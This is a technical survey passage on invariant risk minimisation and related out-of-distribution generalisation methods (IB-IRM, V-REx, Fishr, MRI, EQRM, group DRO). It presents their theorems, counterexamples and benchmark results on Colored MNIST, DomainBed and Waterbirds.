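Even full IRM compares environments only at feature values they share. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Prediction with Invariant Risk Minimization*, point out that if a representation encodes which environment an example comes from, there are no shared values to compare. Such a representation achieves a lower training loss than the invariant feature when the environment predicts the label better. They call this case strong triangle spuriousness because the label, environment and spurious feature are all strongly correlated.

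They built a version of Colored MNIST to show this. Label 1 makes up 90% of the first training environment and 10% of the second. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time. Images with label 1 are mostly green in the first environment and mostly blue in the second, and images with label 0 are mostly red in both. An image has its usual colour with probability ρ. In the test environment, most images with label 1 are red.

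The proposed fix adds a penalty that pushes the features of examples with the same label to have the same distribution in every environment. A representation that reveals the environment violates this condition. In the version below, a second network tries to guess the environment from the features and the label, and the representation learns to prevent it. The table gives test accuracy:

| Method | ρ = 0.8 | ρ = 0.85 | ρ = 0.9 |
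| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 30.2% | 27.8% | 24.6% |
| Matching alone | 30.4% | 29.5% | 25.5% |
| IRMv1 | 58.0% | 50.6% | 49.3% |
| IRMv1 with matching | 70.2% | 63.9% | 49.3% |
| Greyscale images | 73.1% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The combination helps at the two lower values of ρ but not at 0.9. The experiment is also a poor test of the overlap problem, because colour does not fully reveal the environment. At ρ = 0.9, 5% of the images in the second environment are green. Only a tenth of these have label 1, compared with over 99% of the green images in the first environment, so full IRM would not use colour as a feature.

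Full IRM would also reject the digit. If the digit gave the same 75% or 25% chance of label 1 in both environments, label 1 could make up at most 75% of either, not 90%. The distribution of digits given the label can stay fixed, however, and the matching penalty favours this.

Guo and colleagues designed the fix for the overlap gap, but exact matching would also exclude the extra solution in the two-bit failure case, because that solution's outputs for a given label depend on β. It would also select X₁ in the example with unequal losses. It does not address sampling noise, and it discards useful features whose distribution given the label changes.

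## Classification, support overlap and the information bottleneck, 2021

In the original Colored MNIST, random noise flips a quarter of the labels and the colour depends on the final label, so colour carries information about the label that the digit does not. In photographs of animals, the background usually adds no information about the label once the animal's shape is known, because people label the photographs by looking at the animal. Ahuja and colleagues showed that invariance is not enough for out-of-distribution generalisation in this second case, even with linear models and unlimited data.

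### Fully and partially informative features

Invariant features are fully informative if, once they are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label in any environment. Otherwise they are partially informative, as the digit is in the original Colored MNIST.

A second version of Colored MNIST has no label noise, so the digit's shape fully determines the label. The ten digits are the ten classes, and each digit has its own colour. In one training environment, every image has its digit's colour. In the other, 90% of images do and the rest have random colours. At test time, all colours are random. IRMv1 loses its advantage over ERM in this version, with a test accuracy of 61.5% against 60.3% for ERM. A network trained on images whose colours are unrelated to the digit reaches 99.0%.

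When the invariant features are fully informative, the distribution of the label given the *whole* input is the same in every environment, which is ordinary covariate shift. The whole input is then an invariant representation, so a learner can satisfy the IRM constraint without discarding the spurious features.

A two-bit example shows what can go wrong. Let x₁ be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let the label equal x₁. The spurious bit x₂ agrees with x₁ with probability p, which is above ½ and differs between environments. Consider the classifiers that output 1 when

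w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ ≥ ½(w₁ + w₂).

Every such classifier with w₁ > |w₂| classifies all four possible inputs correctly, so it has zero error in every training environment, however many there are, and satisfies the IRM constraint for classification error. But if x₂ can take new values, such as an unusually intense colour, only the classifiers with w₂ = 0 are safe. With w₁ = 1 and w₂ = ½, the threshold is ¾, so an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 3 scores 1.5 and is misclassified.

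### Two hyperplanes that fit the same data

Ahuja and colleagues' general model has a vector z of at least two invariant features and a vector of spurious features. The label is 1 if w*·z ≥ 0 and 0 otherwise, except that random noise flips it with probability q < ½. The learner receives an invertible linear mixture of all the features. In training, the invariant features are bounded and *strictly separable*, meaning that, for some c > 0, every z lies at least a distance c from the hyperplane w*·z = 0.

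Theorem 2 shows that if new environments can have any distribution of features, no deterministic algorithm can guarantee the lowest possible OOD risk, q.

The proof tilts the hyperplane slightly. Suppose the true rule is "label 1 if z₁ ≥ 0", and every training example has |z₁| ≥ 1 and |z₂| ≤ 5. The rule "label 1 if z₁ + 0.1z₂ ≥ 0" changes each training score by at most 0.5, so no training label changes. But at z = (1, −20), the first rule gives label 1 and the second gives label 0. In general, if no training vector is longer than B, any tilt of length up to c/(2B) leaves the training labels unchanged. Infinitely many rules could therefore have produced the same data. An algorithm returns one classifier, which can match at most one of these rules. If another rule is the true one, the classifier has an error of 1 − q in an environment concentrated on a point where it disagrees with that rule.

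This argument does not apply to linear regression, where each label gives the value of w*·z plus noise rather than only the side of the hyperplane the point is on. Adding 0.1z₂ to the prediction would change it by 0.4 at z₂ = 4, and a learner with enough data would detect the error. The training data can therefore determine the weights exactly, and because the rule is linear, those weights remain correct at any distance from the training data. Ahuja and colleagues check that training features from a bounded region can satisfy the general-position condition in the 2019 theorem by Arjovsky and colleagues, so the theorem does not require support overlap.

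For classification, Ahuja et al. (2021) also assume that the invariant features have support overlap, meaning that any value these features take in a new environment lies in the support of some training environment, though the frequencies of the values may change. They call this condition necessary, which is too strong. Deng and Jia (2022), in *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, point out that it is enough for every linear classifier of the invariant features that is optimal in training to be optimal in the new environment too. For example, a point halfway between two training points with the same true label may lie outside the training support, but any linear classifier that classifies both points correctly also classifies the midpoint correctly.

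### When ERM and IRM succeed or fail together

Even when the invariant features have support overlap, the spurious ones may not. Theorem 3 covers both cases, assuming the spurious features are bounded in training.

ERM and IRM both succeed if the training support contains every combination of invariant and spurious values that may occur. Any classifier with the minimum training error agrees with the true rule on that support, and new environments contain no inputs outside it. Some of these classifiers use spurious features, but this does not increase their error in new environments.

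If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, ERM and IRM both fail, in the sense that their optimal solutions include classifiers that generalise badly, though training may not find one. The proof again tilts the hyperplane, this time towards a spurious feature. A small enough weight on that feature changes no prediction on the training data, so the classifier has error q in every training environment. No classifier can do better, so it is optimal in all of them and satisfies the IRM constraint. In a new environment, a large enough value of the spurious feature reverses its prediction.

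The combinations of feature values that occur in training matter, as well as the separate values. In the conference version of the theorem, Ahuja and colleagues required only that each spurious value occur in training, and the other version corrects this. If all training cows stand on grass and all camels on sand, both animals and both backgrounds occur in training, but a classifier that uses only the background has zero training error and misclassifies a cow on sand.

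Koyama and Yamaguchi (2020), in *When can we formulate the Out-of-Distribution Generalization problem as an invariance problem?*, prove that predicting from an invariant feature is OOD-optimal, even in non-linear models, if any allowed environment can be modified into another allowed one where the rest of the input adds no information about the label. In their illustration, a photographer recreates the wind and light of an outdoor picture of a dog in a studio, in front of a green screen. To find such a feature, they propose choosing the invariant feature with the most information about the label. This doesn't break the tie in the two-bit example, because x₁ alone and the pair (x₁, x₂) are both invariant and equally informative.

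### Choosing the representation with the least entropy

Ahuja and colleagues break the tie with the information bottleneck, a principle that Tishby, Pereira and Bialek proposed in 2000. It favours representations that compress the input as far as possible while keeping what is relevant to the label. For a representation Φ that is a fixed function of the input, the information it keeps about the input equals its entropy,

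H(Φ) = −Σ P(Φ = h) log P(Φ = h), summing over its possible values h.

In the two-bit example with p = 0.9, x₁ has an entropy of 1 bit and the pair has an entropy of about 1.47 bits. The spurious bit also has an entropy of 1 bit, but predicting from it alone gives the wrong label 10% of the time. x₁ therefore has the lowest entropy of the representations that allow zero error.

When the invariant features are only partially informative, low entropy is not enough to exclude spurious features. Suppose the label is 1 if exactly one of two fair coin tosses is heads, but noise flips it 25% of the time. A spurious bit copies the noisy label, with an error rate of 10% in one environment and 20% in another. This bit predicts the label better than the coins do and has lower entropy, 1 bit against 2. Only invariance rules it out, because its error rate differs between the environments.

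Some problems need both the invariance constraint and entropy minimisation. In one example, the label is a noisy copy of an invariant bit, and there are two spurious bits. One is a copy of the label whose reliability varies between environments, so the invariance constraint excludes it. The other is a noisy copy of the invariant bit. The constraint allows this bit, but it adds nothing to the prediction once the invariant bit is known, so minimising entropy removes it.

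The combined method, IB-IRM, solves this problem:

minimise Σ Hᵉ(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, summing over the training environments,

subject to: the average training risk is at most a threshold r, and w is optimal on top of Φ in every training environment.

Without the last constraint, the method is called IB-ERM.

### What the bottleneck guarantees

Theorem 4 has one part for each kind of invariant feature. The first concerns classification with fully informative features. It assumes that the invariant features are bounded, strictly separable and have support overlap, and that in training the spurious features satisfy

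z_spu = A·z + W,

where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded noise with mean zero, independent of z. With r = q, every solution of IB-ERM or IB-IRM then has the lowest possible OOD risk. The spurious features need no support overlap, and the theorem sets no minimum number of environments.

A classifier's score can be written as a·z + b·z_spu. Substituting the equation for z_spu turns it into (a + bA)·z + b·W. If the classifier has the minimum training error, the score has the correct sign for every value of the noise W, including values that push it towards the wrong side. Dropping b·W therefore leaves every classification unchanged. It also lowers the entropy, because the sum of two independent, bounded, non-constant variables has more entropy than either of them. A solution with minimum entropy must therefore have b = 0.

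The second part covers linear regression when the spurious features are correlated with the noise in the label. It keeps the assumptions of the 2019 theorem, with more than 2d environments in general position, and sets the threshold r between the variance of the noise and that of the label, which excludes the predictor that always outputs 0. Under these conditions, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. Ahuja and colleagues recommend IB-IRM when it is unclear which case applies, because it is the only one of the four methods with a guarantee in both.

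The weak point is the equation for z_spu, which makes the spurious features a noisy version of the invariant ones. Deng and Jia give two examples in which the spurious feature is simpler, so minimising entropy selects it:

- **The invariant feature is the noisy one.** The spurious feature is always −2 in the first training environment and always 2 in the second. The invariant feature equals the spurious feature plus or minus 1, and its sign determines the label. The spurious feature predicts the label perfectly and has zero entropy within each environment. In a test environment where it is always 1 and the invariant feature is −1 or 3, a classifier that uses it has an error of 50%.
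- **The spurious feature depends on the label.** The invariant feature takes six values with equal probability, so its entropy is about 2.6 bits. The spurious feature takes two values, one for each label, and has 1 bit. If the test environment swaps those two values, the error is 100%.

Both examples satisfy support overlap of the invariant feature. Deng and Jia prove that ERM, IRM and both bottleneck methods fail whenever a hyperplane can separate the spurious features in training by label and those features have less entropy than the invariant features. Such separation is likely when there are many more spurious dimensions than environments, as in images.

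The remedy adds information from outside the training data. The algorithm sets the features IB-ERM extracted to extreme values in both directions and asks a person to label the altered examples. If the two labels are the same, the extracted features are spurious, so the algorithm removes them and starts again. On the original Colored MNIST, this method reached a test accuracy of 60.0%, compared with 43.8% for IB-IRM and 20.4% for IRM in the same experiment. The method can work with a single environment, but a person must still be able to recognise the altered inputs.

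### The linear unit tests

Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021), in *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, designed small problems on which to test such methods. By default, each has five invariant features, five spurious ones, three environments and 10,000 examples per environment:

- **Example 1** is a regression in which the features include causes and effects of the label.
- **Example 2** imitates cows and camels. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of the examples in the three training environments. The animal features are fully informative but a hundred times smaller than the background features.
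- **Example 3** is a classification problem in which the invariant features separate the classes by a small margin, and the spurious features separate them by a larger one that changes between environments.

Each problem also has a version that rotates all the features together, so no single input is purely invariant or spurious. Shuffling the spurious features across examples in the test data breaks their link with the label.

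Example 2 is hard because a classifier that ignores the background needs very large weights on the animal features. Gradient descent takes a long time to reach such weights, and most forms of regularisation penalise them. In the first experiments, ERM and IRMv1 both had test errors of 40–50% on Example 2, although a model trained on shuffled backgrounds had none. IRMv1 came close to that standard only on Example 1. With about six environments it also did well on Example 3, where Aubin and colleagues expected success because no invariant boundary can then rely on the spurious features alone. (Example 3 closely follows the Gaussian model by Rosenfeld and colleagues.)

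To train the bottleneck methods, Ahuja and colleagues replaced the entropy with the variance of the output. IB-IRM adds γ·Var(Φ) to the IRMv1 objective, and IB-ERM does the same without the IRMv1 penalty (λ = 0). Variance can stand in for entropy because a Gaussian has the most entropy of all continuous distributions with a given variance, so reducing the variance reduces an upper bound on the entropy. In Example 2, the penalty has the further advantage of limiting the size of the output rather than the size of the weights.

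The table gives average test errors over 50 datasets:

| Test | Environments | ERM | IRMv1 | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Example 2 | 3 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Example 2 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| Example 2, rotated | 3 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
| Example 2, rotated | 6 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.45 |
| Example 3 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Example 3 | 6 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

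With three environments, the results on Example 2 are consistent with Theorem 4. With six, IB-IRM does no better than ERM, which the theorem does not explain, since more environments do not weaken its guarantee. The theorem applies to exact solutions of a constrained problem, but the experiment minimised a sum of penalties. IB-ERM's result shows that a good solution was available to IB-IRM, because the two methods are almost the same when λ is very small.

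The most likely cause is the choice of λ and γ. Ahuja and colleagues tried 20 random settings and kept the one with the lowest error on held-out data from the training environments. That error can be just as low for a classifier that uses the background, which does no harm in training, as for one that ignores it. The IRMv1 penalty itself may also be fragile, since Xiao and Madhyastha found in *A call for better unit testing for invariant risk minimisation* (2021) that it can be unstable under small changes to the optimal regression. Variance is also only a rough substitute for entropy, and Deng and Jia attribute the fluctuating results of their own method to it.

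The results on images are more modest. On the Colored MNIST version without label noise, both bottleneck methods reached 71.8% accuracy, closing less than a third of the gap between ERM (60.3%) and the network trained on uncorrelated colours (99.0%). On Terra Incognita, with one camera site held out, ERM reached 49.8%, IB-ERM 56.4% and IB-IRM 54.1%, but these are averages over only three runs.

On the original Colored MNIST, IB-IRM reached 67.7% and IRMv1 67.0%, but only because Ahuja and colleagues chose the settings with data from the test environment. When they chose them with data from the training environments instead, all four methods scored between 16% and 19%.

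### How fast training drops the spurious feature

In the two-bit example, gradient descent on the exponential loss eventually finds the right classifier even without a penalty, but very slowly. Ahuja and colleagues calculated how much the variance penalty speeds up training.

Recode the bits as −1 and 1, and let u = w₁ + w₂ and v = w₁ − w₂. These are the margins by which the classifier is right when the two bits agree and when they disagree. If they agree with probability p, the IB-ERM objective is

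p(e⁻ᵘ + γu²) + (1 − p)(e⁻ᵛ + γv²).

The two brackets have the same form, so the best u equals the best v and w₂ = 0. Without the penalty (γ = 0), both margins grow without bound, at a logarithmic rate. The margin u grows faster at first because agreement is more common, and v always stays smaller than u. The ratio of w₂ to w₁ shrinks only because both margins keep growing.

For p = 0.9 and γ = 0.58, Theorem 5 gives a time by which the ratio is at most 0.001 under IB-ERM but still at least 0.09 under ERM. Solving the ERM equations exactly gives a ratio of about 0.15 at that time, and ERM would need a training time of roughly 10⁴⁷⁷ to reach 0.001. This comparison covers only the variance penalty in a noise-free example with two features. Ahuja and colleagues left the joint effect of both penalties in IB-IRM to future work.

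## Later objectives and their record against ordinary training, 2020–2026

Most successors to IRM keep its general form, in which a learner seeks a low average training loss subject to a condition that should hold in every environment. Some keep IRM's condition and change how the learner enforces it. Others require a different quantity, such as the risk, to be equal across environments.

### Two reformulations of the IRM constraint

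Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*, give each of the m training environments its own classifier wᵉ and predict with the average of all m. Each environment is a player in a game and chooses wᵉ to minimise its own risk,

Rᵉ( (1/m)(w¹ + … + wᵐ) ∘ Φ ),

while the other classifiers stay fixed. At a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower its risk by changing only its own classifier.

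The averages at equilibrium are exactly the invariant predictors, provided that sums and multiples of allowed classifiers are also allowed (Theorem 1). With m players, any one of them can turn the average into any classifier w by choosing m·w minus the sum of the others. The average at equilibrium must therefore be optimal in every environment, which is the IRM constraint. The theorem covers non-linear classifiers but adds no guarantee about unseen environments.

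If the classifiers are linear and their weights are bounded, an equilibrium always exists, but it may not be invariant. Suppose there is one feature, whose best weight is 1 in the first environment and 2 in the second, and each player's weight must lie between −10 and 10. At equilibrium, the two players' weights are −8 and 10. Their average is 1, which is not optimal in the second environment.

*Invariant Risk Minimization Is A Total Variation Model* (Lai and Wang, 2024) connects IRMv1 to total variation, which measures how much a function changes overall. Let gₑ be the slope of the risk in environment e with respect to the classifier. IRMv1 penalises the average of gₑ², and Lai and Wang propose penalising the square of the average |gₑ| instead. For slopes of 1 and 0, the two penalties are 0.5 and 0.25. In image restoration, the absolute-value form removes noise but keeps sharp edges, and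 Lai and Wang expect it to preserve invariant features similarly. However, both penalties are zero exactly when every slope is zero, so if both are evaluated at w = 1, as in IRMv1, they allow the same predictors at full strength, including the extra solutions in the two-bit example.

Out-of-distribution generalisation also requires a penalty weight that varies with Φ. Wang, Lai and Zhong (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization for Total Variation Based Invariant Risk Minimization*, learn this weight with a second set of parameters, trained to make the penalty as large as possible. They prove that any solution is a "semi-Nash equilibrium", meaning that Φ is the best choice when the weight is always set to maximise the penalty for the chosen Φ. This result nearly restates the definition of a solution and does not bound the risk in a new environment.

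### Equal risks

Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, replace IRM's condition with equal risks. Their main method, V-REx, minimises

Σ Rᵉ(f) + λ·Var(R¹(f), …, Rᵐ(f)).

A related method, MM-REx, minimises the largest weighted sum of the training risks, where the weights add up to 1 and may be negative. With two environments and weights of at least −1, this is twice the larger risk minus the smaller one, which is the risk that would result if the change from the easier environment to the harder one went twice as far.

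In the two-bit version of Colored MNIST, equal risks are enough. With a = 1 − 2α and b = 1 − 2β, the loss of the predictor w₁X₁ + w₂X₂ is

½(1 + w₁² + w₂² − 2aw₁) + b·w₂(aw₁ − 1).

If the loss is the same for two values of β, the last term must be zero. The rest of the loss is lowest at w₁ = a and w₂ = 0, which is the correct rule for any α, including values where linear IRM fails.

But equal risks do not always imply an invariant predictor. In the model from Arjovsky's thesis, X₂ equals βY plus noise, with β = 10 and β = 20 in training. The table compares three predictors:

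| Predictor | Risk at β = 10 | Risk at β = 20 | Sum | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM: 0.185X₁ + 0.054X₂ | 0.285 | 0.084 | 0.370 | 0.0101 |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.204X₁ + 0.060X₂ | 0.204 | 0.204 | 0.407 | 0 |

The V-REx objective is 0.370 + 0.0101λ for ERM, 2 for X₁ and 0.407 for the last predictor. No value of λ makes V-REx select X₁, because the last predictor's objective is always lower. In a new environment with β = −200, the last predictor has an error of about 332, which is worse than ERM's 277.

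A third training environment solves the problem because, if X₂ has any weight, the risk is a quadratic function of β, which takes the same value at no more than two points. Krueger and colleagues use a similar argument to prove that only the true causal weights give equal risks if the environments include three interventions on each input variable, each fixing it at a different value (Theorem 1). The theorem assumes a linear model in which the inputs include all the causes of Y, nobody intervenes on Y, and the noise in Y is the same everywhere. Theorem 2 drops the linearity assumption but requires equal risks under every possible intervention on the inputs.

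V-REx relies on the assumption that label noise is the same in every environment. In the three-variable example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the correct rule, Y = X₁, has risks of 10 and 20, and the only linear predictor with equal risks is Y = X₂, whose risk is 1 in both environments. V-REx therefore moves towards the spurious variable as λ grows. Krueger and colleagues also found that V-REx performs poorly in simulations where the label noise varies.

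Fishr, the method by Ramé and colleagues, compares gradients as well as risks. For each weight in the network, or only those in the final layer to save computation, it calculates the variance of the loss gradient over the examples in one environment. If vₑ is the vector of these variances and v̄ is its average over environments, the penalty is

(1/m) Σ ‖vₑ − v̄‖².

For the bias of the final classifier, the gradient is the predicted probability minus the label, so this part of the penalty compares squared errors, much as V-REx compares risks. For the other weights, the gradient variance approximates the curvature of the loss. If the loss curves 100 times more sharply in environment B than in A along some direction, a change in the weights that raises the loss by ε in A raises it by 100ε in B. Ramé and colleagues prove that a measure of such inconsistency equals a difference in risks plus a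 curvature term, assuming that the environments share a minimum and the loss is quadratic around it. The result compares training environments and gives no bound for new ones.

### Equal average outputs for each label

IRM requires the average label for each output to be the same in every environment. In *The Missing Invariance Principle Found*, Huh and Baidya (2022) propose the reverse, MRI, which requires the average output for each label, E[f(Xᵉ) | Yᵉ = y], to be the same in every environment. Their practical version, MRI-v1, requires only that E[f(Xᵉ)Yᵉ] be the same across environments.

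When invariant and spurious features are mixed linearly, MRI-v1 provably removes all d_s spurious features if there are more than d_s training environments in general position. The proof assumes that the label frequencies and the distribution of the invariant features given the label are the same in every environment. The invariant features then contribute the same amount to E[fY] in each environment. Since MRI-v1 requires E[fY] to be constant across environments, the contribution of the spurious features, wₛ·E[zₛY], must also be constant. When the vectors E[zₛY] differ in d_s independent directions, this is possible only if the weights wₛ are all zero. Subspace recovery needs about as many environments.

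The next table shows which linear predictor each condition selects from two training environments, with infinite data and exact enforcement:

| What changes between environments | Correct rule | Linear IRM | Equal risks | MRI-v1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Link from Y to X₂ (β = 10, 20) | X₁ | X₁, tied with −0.80X₁ + 0.06X₂ | 0.20X₁ + 0.06X₂ | X₁ |
| Noise in X₁ and Y (σ² = 10, 20) | X₁ | X₁ | X₂ | 0 |
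| Reliability of colour (two bits, α = 0.1) | 0.8X₁ | 0.63X₁ + 0.33X₂ | 0.8X₁ | 0.8X₁ |

None of the three conditions gives the correct rule in every row. MRI-v1 fails in the second row because the variance of the label changes. In that row, E[fY] = σ²(w₁ + 2w₂), where w₁ and w₂ are the weights on X₁ and X₂. This is constant across environments only if f is a multiple of X₂ − 2X₁, which is uncorrelated with Y, so the best remaining prediction is 0.

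All of these methods need to know which environment each example comes from. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses only the order in which the data were collected. A robot's training data, for example, may show the light changing gradually over a day. The method learns a sequence of features in which a statistical test detects no change in distribution, either overall or within each label. The paper's proposition bounds the test's false-alarm rate but does not bound the error in new environments.

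### A chosen quantile of the risk

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, consider average risk too lenient and worst-case risk too cautious. They treat environments as random draws from a meta-distribution and solve

minimise t over f and t, subject to P(Rᵉ(f) ≤ t) ≥ α.

With α = 0.9, the predictor's risk is at most t in 90% of environments. Setting α to 0.5 gives the median risk, and 1 gives the worst case. The practical algorithm, EQRM, fits a smooth distribution to the training risks and minimises its α-quantile. If that distribution is Gaussian, the quantile is the mean risk plus about 1.28 standard deviations for α = 0.9, or 2.33 for α = 0.99.

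Eastwood and colleagues prove that the estimated quantile approaches the true one, for all predictors in the class at once, as the numbers of environments and examples per environment grow. The theorem allows any kind of shift, but new environments must come from the same meta-distribution as the training environments. Its guarantee is also precise only when there are many environments.

As α approaches 1, the multiple of the standard deviation grows without limit, and EQRM converges to the predictor with the lowest risk among those whose risk is equal across environments. In linear models, this is the causal predictor if its risk is the same in every environment and all other equal-risk predictors have higher risk. EQRM therefore shares V-REx's weaknesses in this limit. It fails when label noise varies between environments, and with only two environments there may be a second solution.

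### What gradient descent finds

The results so far describe exact solutions, which training may not reach. For linear predictors with squared loss, MRI-v1 is the easiest case because its constraint is linear and the problem is convex. Huh and Baidya ran gradient descent from several starting points on a problem with one invariant and one spurious feature. MRI-v1 always reached the correct solution, while IRMv1 usually ended elsewhere. They offer no proof that training reaches the correct solution for non-linear networks.

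The players in IRM games take turns to lower their own risks, and there is no general proof that this process reaches an equilibrium. In one version, Φ is the identity, so the classifiers take the whole input. On Colored MNIST, the best prediction from the whole image differs between the two environments, so this game has no equilibrium if the classifiers are fully flexible. In the one-feature example without the bound of 10, if each player made its exact best response, the average of the two weights would alternate between 1 and 2 forever while the weights moved further apart.

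Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues saw training accuracy oscillate on a clothing version of Colored MNIST, between about 88%, when the model relied on colour, and 75%, when it mostly did not. They stopped training in the low-accuracy state, using a threshold chosen by looking at the accuracy plot. On Colored MNIST itself, this version of their method reached a test accuracy of 59.9%, compared with 62.8% for IRMv1, but its accuracy varied much less between runs. *Linear Regression Games* (2020) seeks guarantees of convergence to approximate solutions in the linear case.

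Wang, Lai and Zhong prove that their algorithm for total-variation IRM converges, but the step sizes alone ensure this. Step k has length 1/kᵖ with p > 1, so with p = 2 the parameters of Φ can move a total distance of at most 1.64. The theorem does not establish that the limit is a semi-Nash equilibrium.

Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, come closer to a theory of training. They use Landau's theory of phase transitions, which expands an energy function in powers of a small quantity, here the model's reliance on a feature. In their main model, the weight on a feature is a product of two trained numbers, wθ, as in a two-layer linear network. One penalty, λ₂γw²/2, is of second order, and another, λ₄γw²θ²/2, is of fourth order, where γ measures how much the feature changes between environments. They prove that the final weight has size

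max(|s| − √(μ(μ + λ₂γ)), 0) / (c + λ₄γ),

where s = E[XY] measures how well the feature predicts the label, c is the curvature of the loss, and μ is the strength of weight decay. With s = 0.5, c = 2.25, μ = 0.2 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.133 without either penalty. The second-order penalty removes the feature completely at λ₂ = 1.05, while a fourth-order penalty with λ₄ = 10 still leaves a weight of 0.024.

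The V-REx and Fishr penalties are mainly of fourth order, so the theory predicts that they gradually shrink the weight on a spurious feature without bringing it to zero. In the two-bit example with α = 0.25, the V-REx solution's weight on colour falls as predicted, from 0.60 at λ = 0 to about 0.08 at λ = 1,000 and about 0.009 at λ = 10,000.

These formulas describe where training can come to rest. The paper also proves a result about training itself. Suppose a network is near the point at which ignoring a feature stops being stable, and let q be its small reliance on that feature. Under continuous-time gradient descent, q approximately follows

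τ·dq/dt = −rq − uq³, with τ and u positive.

A small reliance on the feature shrinks to zero if r is positive and grows to about √(−r/u) if r is negative. The theorem covers finite networks with smooth activations, under a symmetry assumption, but it is purely local, so it does not establish where a deep network ends up from an ordinary random start.

In Eastwood and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, test accuracy depended heavily on the initial weights. Starting from random weights, V-REx, EQRM and IRM reached 55.2%, 53.4% and 52.5%. Starting from weights learned by ordinary training, they reached 71.6%, 71.4% and 69.7%, close to the 72.1% of a network trained on greyscale images.

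### DomainBed and later comparisons

In 2020 it was hard to tell whether any of these methods improved on ERM, because papers used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) introduced DomainBed, a common test with seven datasets, nine baseline algorithms and three rules for choosing settings. They argued that a method without such a rule is incomplete, because no labelled data from the unseen environment is available for tuning. When they implemented ERM carefully, it matched the state of the art on all the datasets.

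Eastwood and colleagues later compared nine methods on five of the image datasets. They held out each environment in turn and chose the settings with data from the training environments. These are some of the accuracies, in per cent:

| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
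| IRM | 78.5 | 83.5 | 64.3 | 47.6 | 33.9 | 61.6 |
| V-REx | 78.3 | 84.9 | 66.4 | 46.4 | 33.6 | 61.9 |
| EQRM | 77.8 | 86.5 | 67.5 | 47.8 | 41.0 | 64.1 |
| CORAL | 78.8 | 86.2 | 68.7 | 47.6 | 41.5 | 64.6 |

IRM and V-REx fall behind ERM mainly on DomainNet. On the other four datasets, the averages of all three methods are within 0.6 points of one another. CORAL, the best method, leads ERM by only 1.3 points. It matches the covariances of features across environments, an approach that can fail badly in theory. Ramé and colleagues report that Fishr was the only method in their comparison to beat ERM on all five datasets.

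The newer papers do not establish that any method is clearly best. Wang, Lai and Zhong report that their 2025 method usually beats the earlier total-variation method, but this does not show an advantage over well-tuned ERM. Wang, He and Cui still describe choosing the objective and penalty strength as an empirical search, and they test their theory on constructed data. Large pretrained models make the benchmarks harder to interpret. If the pretraining data included many sketches, a test set of sketches is not a new environment, so a high score may reflect the pretraining data more than the objective.

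### Whether the benchmarks test the right shifts

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that DomainBed mostly does not test what the theorems cover, which is spurious correlations that change between environments. PACS, for example, changes the style of the image from photographs to paintings, cartoons and sketches. If the object in the image fully determines the label, IRM should have no advantage over ERM, so the similar scores on PACS are consistent with the theory.

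But DomainBed also includes Colored MNIST, which has the kind of shift that IRM targets. With settings chosen on training data, Krueger and colleagues report average accuracies of 52.0% for ERM, 51.8% for IRM and 52.1% for V-REx. A method would average 52% if it scored about 73% on each of the two ordinary environments and 10% on the one with reversed colours. V-REx reached 68.7% on the reversed environment when its settings were tuned on test data, so the obstacle is again the choice of settings.

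Settings that make these objectives work can also be rare. Krueger and colleagues made Colored MNIST harder by giving the training environments very different class frequencies, then tried 340 random combinations of settings. IRM never beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4% of trials.

Eastwood and colleagues make a different objection, that average accuracy hides improvements in the worst environments. They tested this on iWildCam, a set of animal photographs with 243 cameras for training and 48 for testing:

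| Method | Mean risk | 90% quantile | Worst camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ERM | 1.31 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| IRM | 1.53 | 2.36 | 7.46 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Across the cameras, EQRM improves on ERM in both the mean and the tail, so an average would also have shown its advantage. IRM does better than ERM at the 90% quantile but much worse on the worst camera. The objection that averages can hide gains in the tail has better support on a set of molecular graphs with 43,793 test environments. There, EQRM with α = 0.99 had a slightly higher mean risk than ERM (0.053 against 0.051) but a lower risk in the worst environment (7.16 against 16.04).

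## Known groups: reweighting, discarding data and using spurious features, 2019–2026

The methods so far use differences between environments to find out which features are spurious, but sometimes people already know. In Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures with land or water backgrounds, every training image has labels for both the bird and the background. Each combination of the two labels is a group, and the aim is to keep the highest error in any of the four groups, called the worst-group error, low. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show waterbirds on land, so a classifier can misclassify most of that group and still have a low average error.

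### Minimising the loss of the worst group

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, train networks with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO). If P_g is the distribution of examples in group g, the objective is to minimise

max E[ℓ(f(x), y)] under P_g, over all groups g.

This also minimises the largest loss over all mixtures of the groups, because the loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses. If the error is at most 10% in each of the four groups, it is at most 10% in any new environment that contains the same groups in different proportions.

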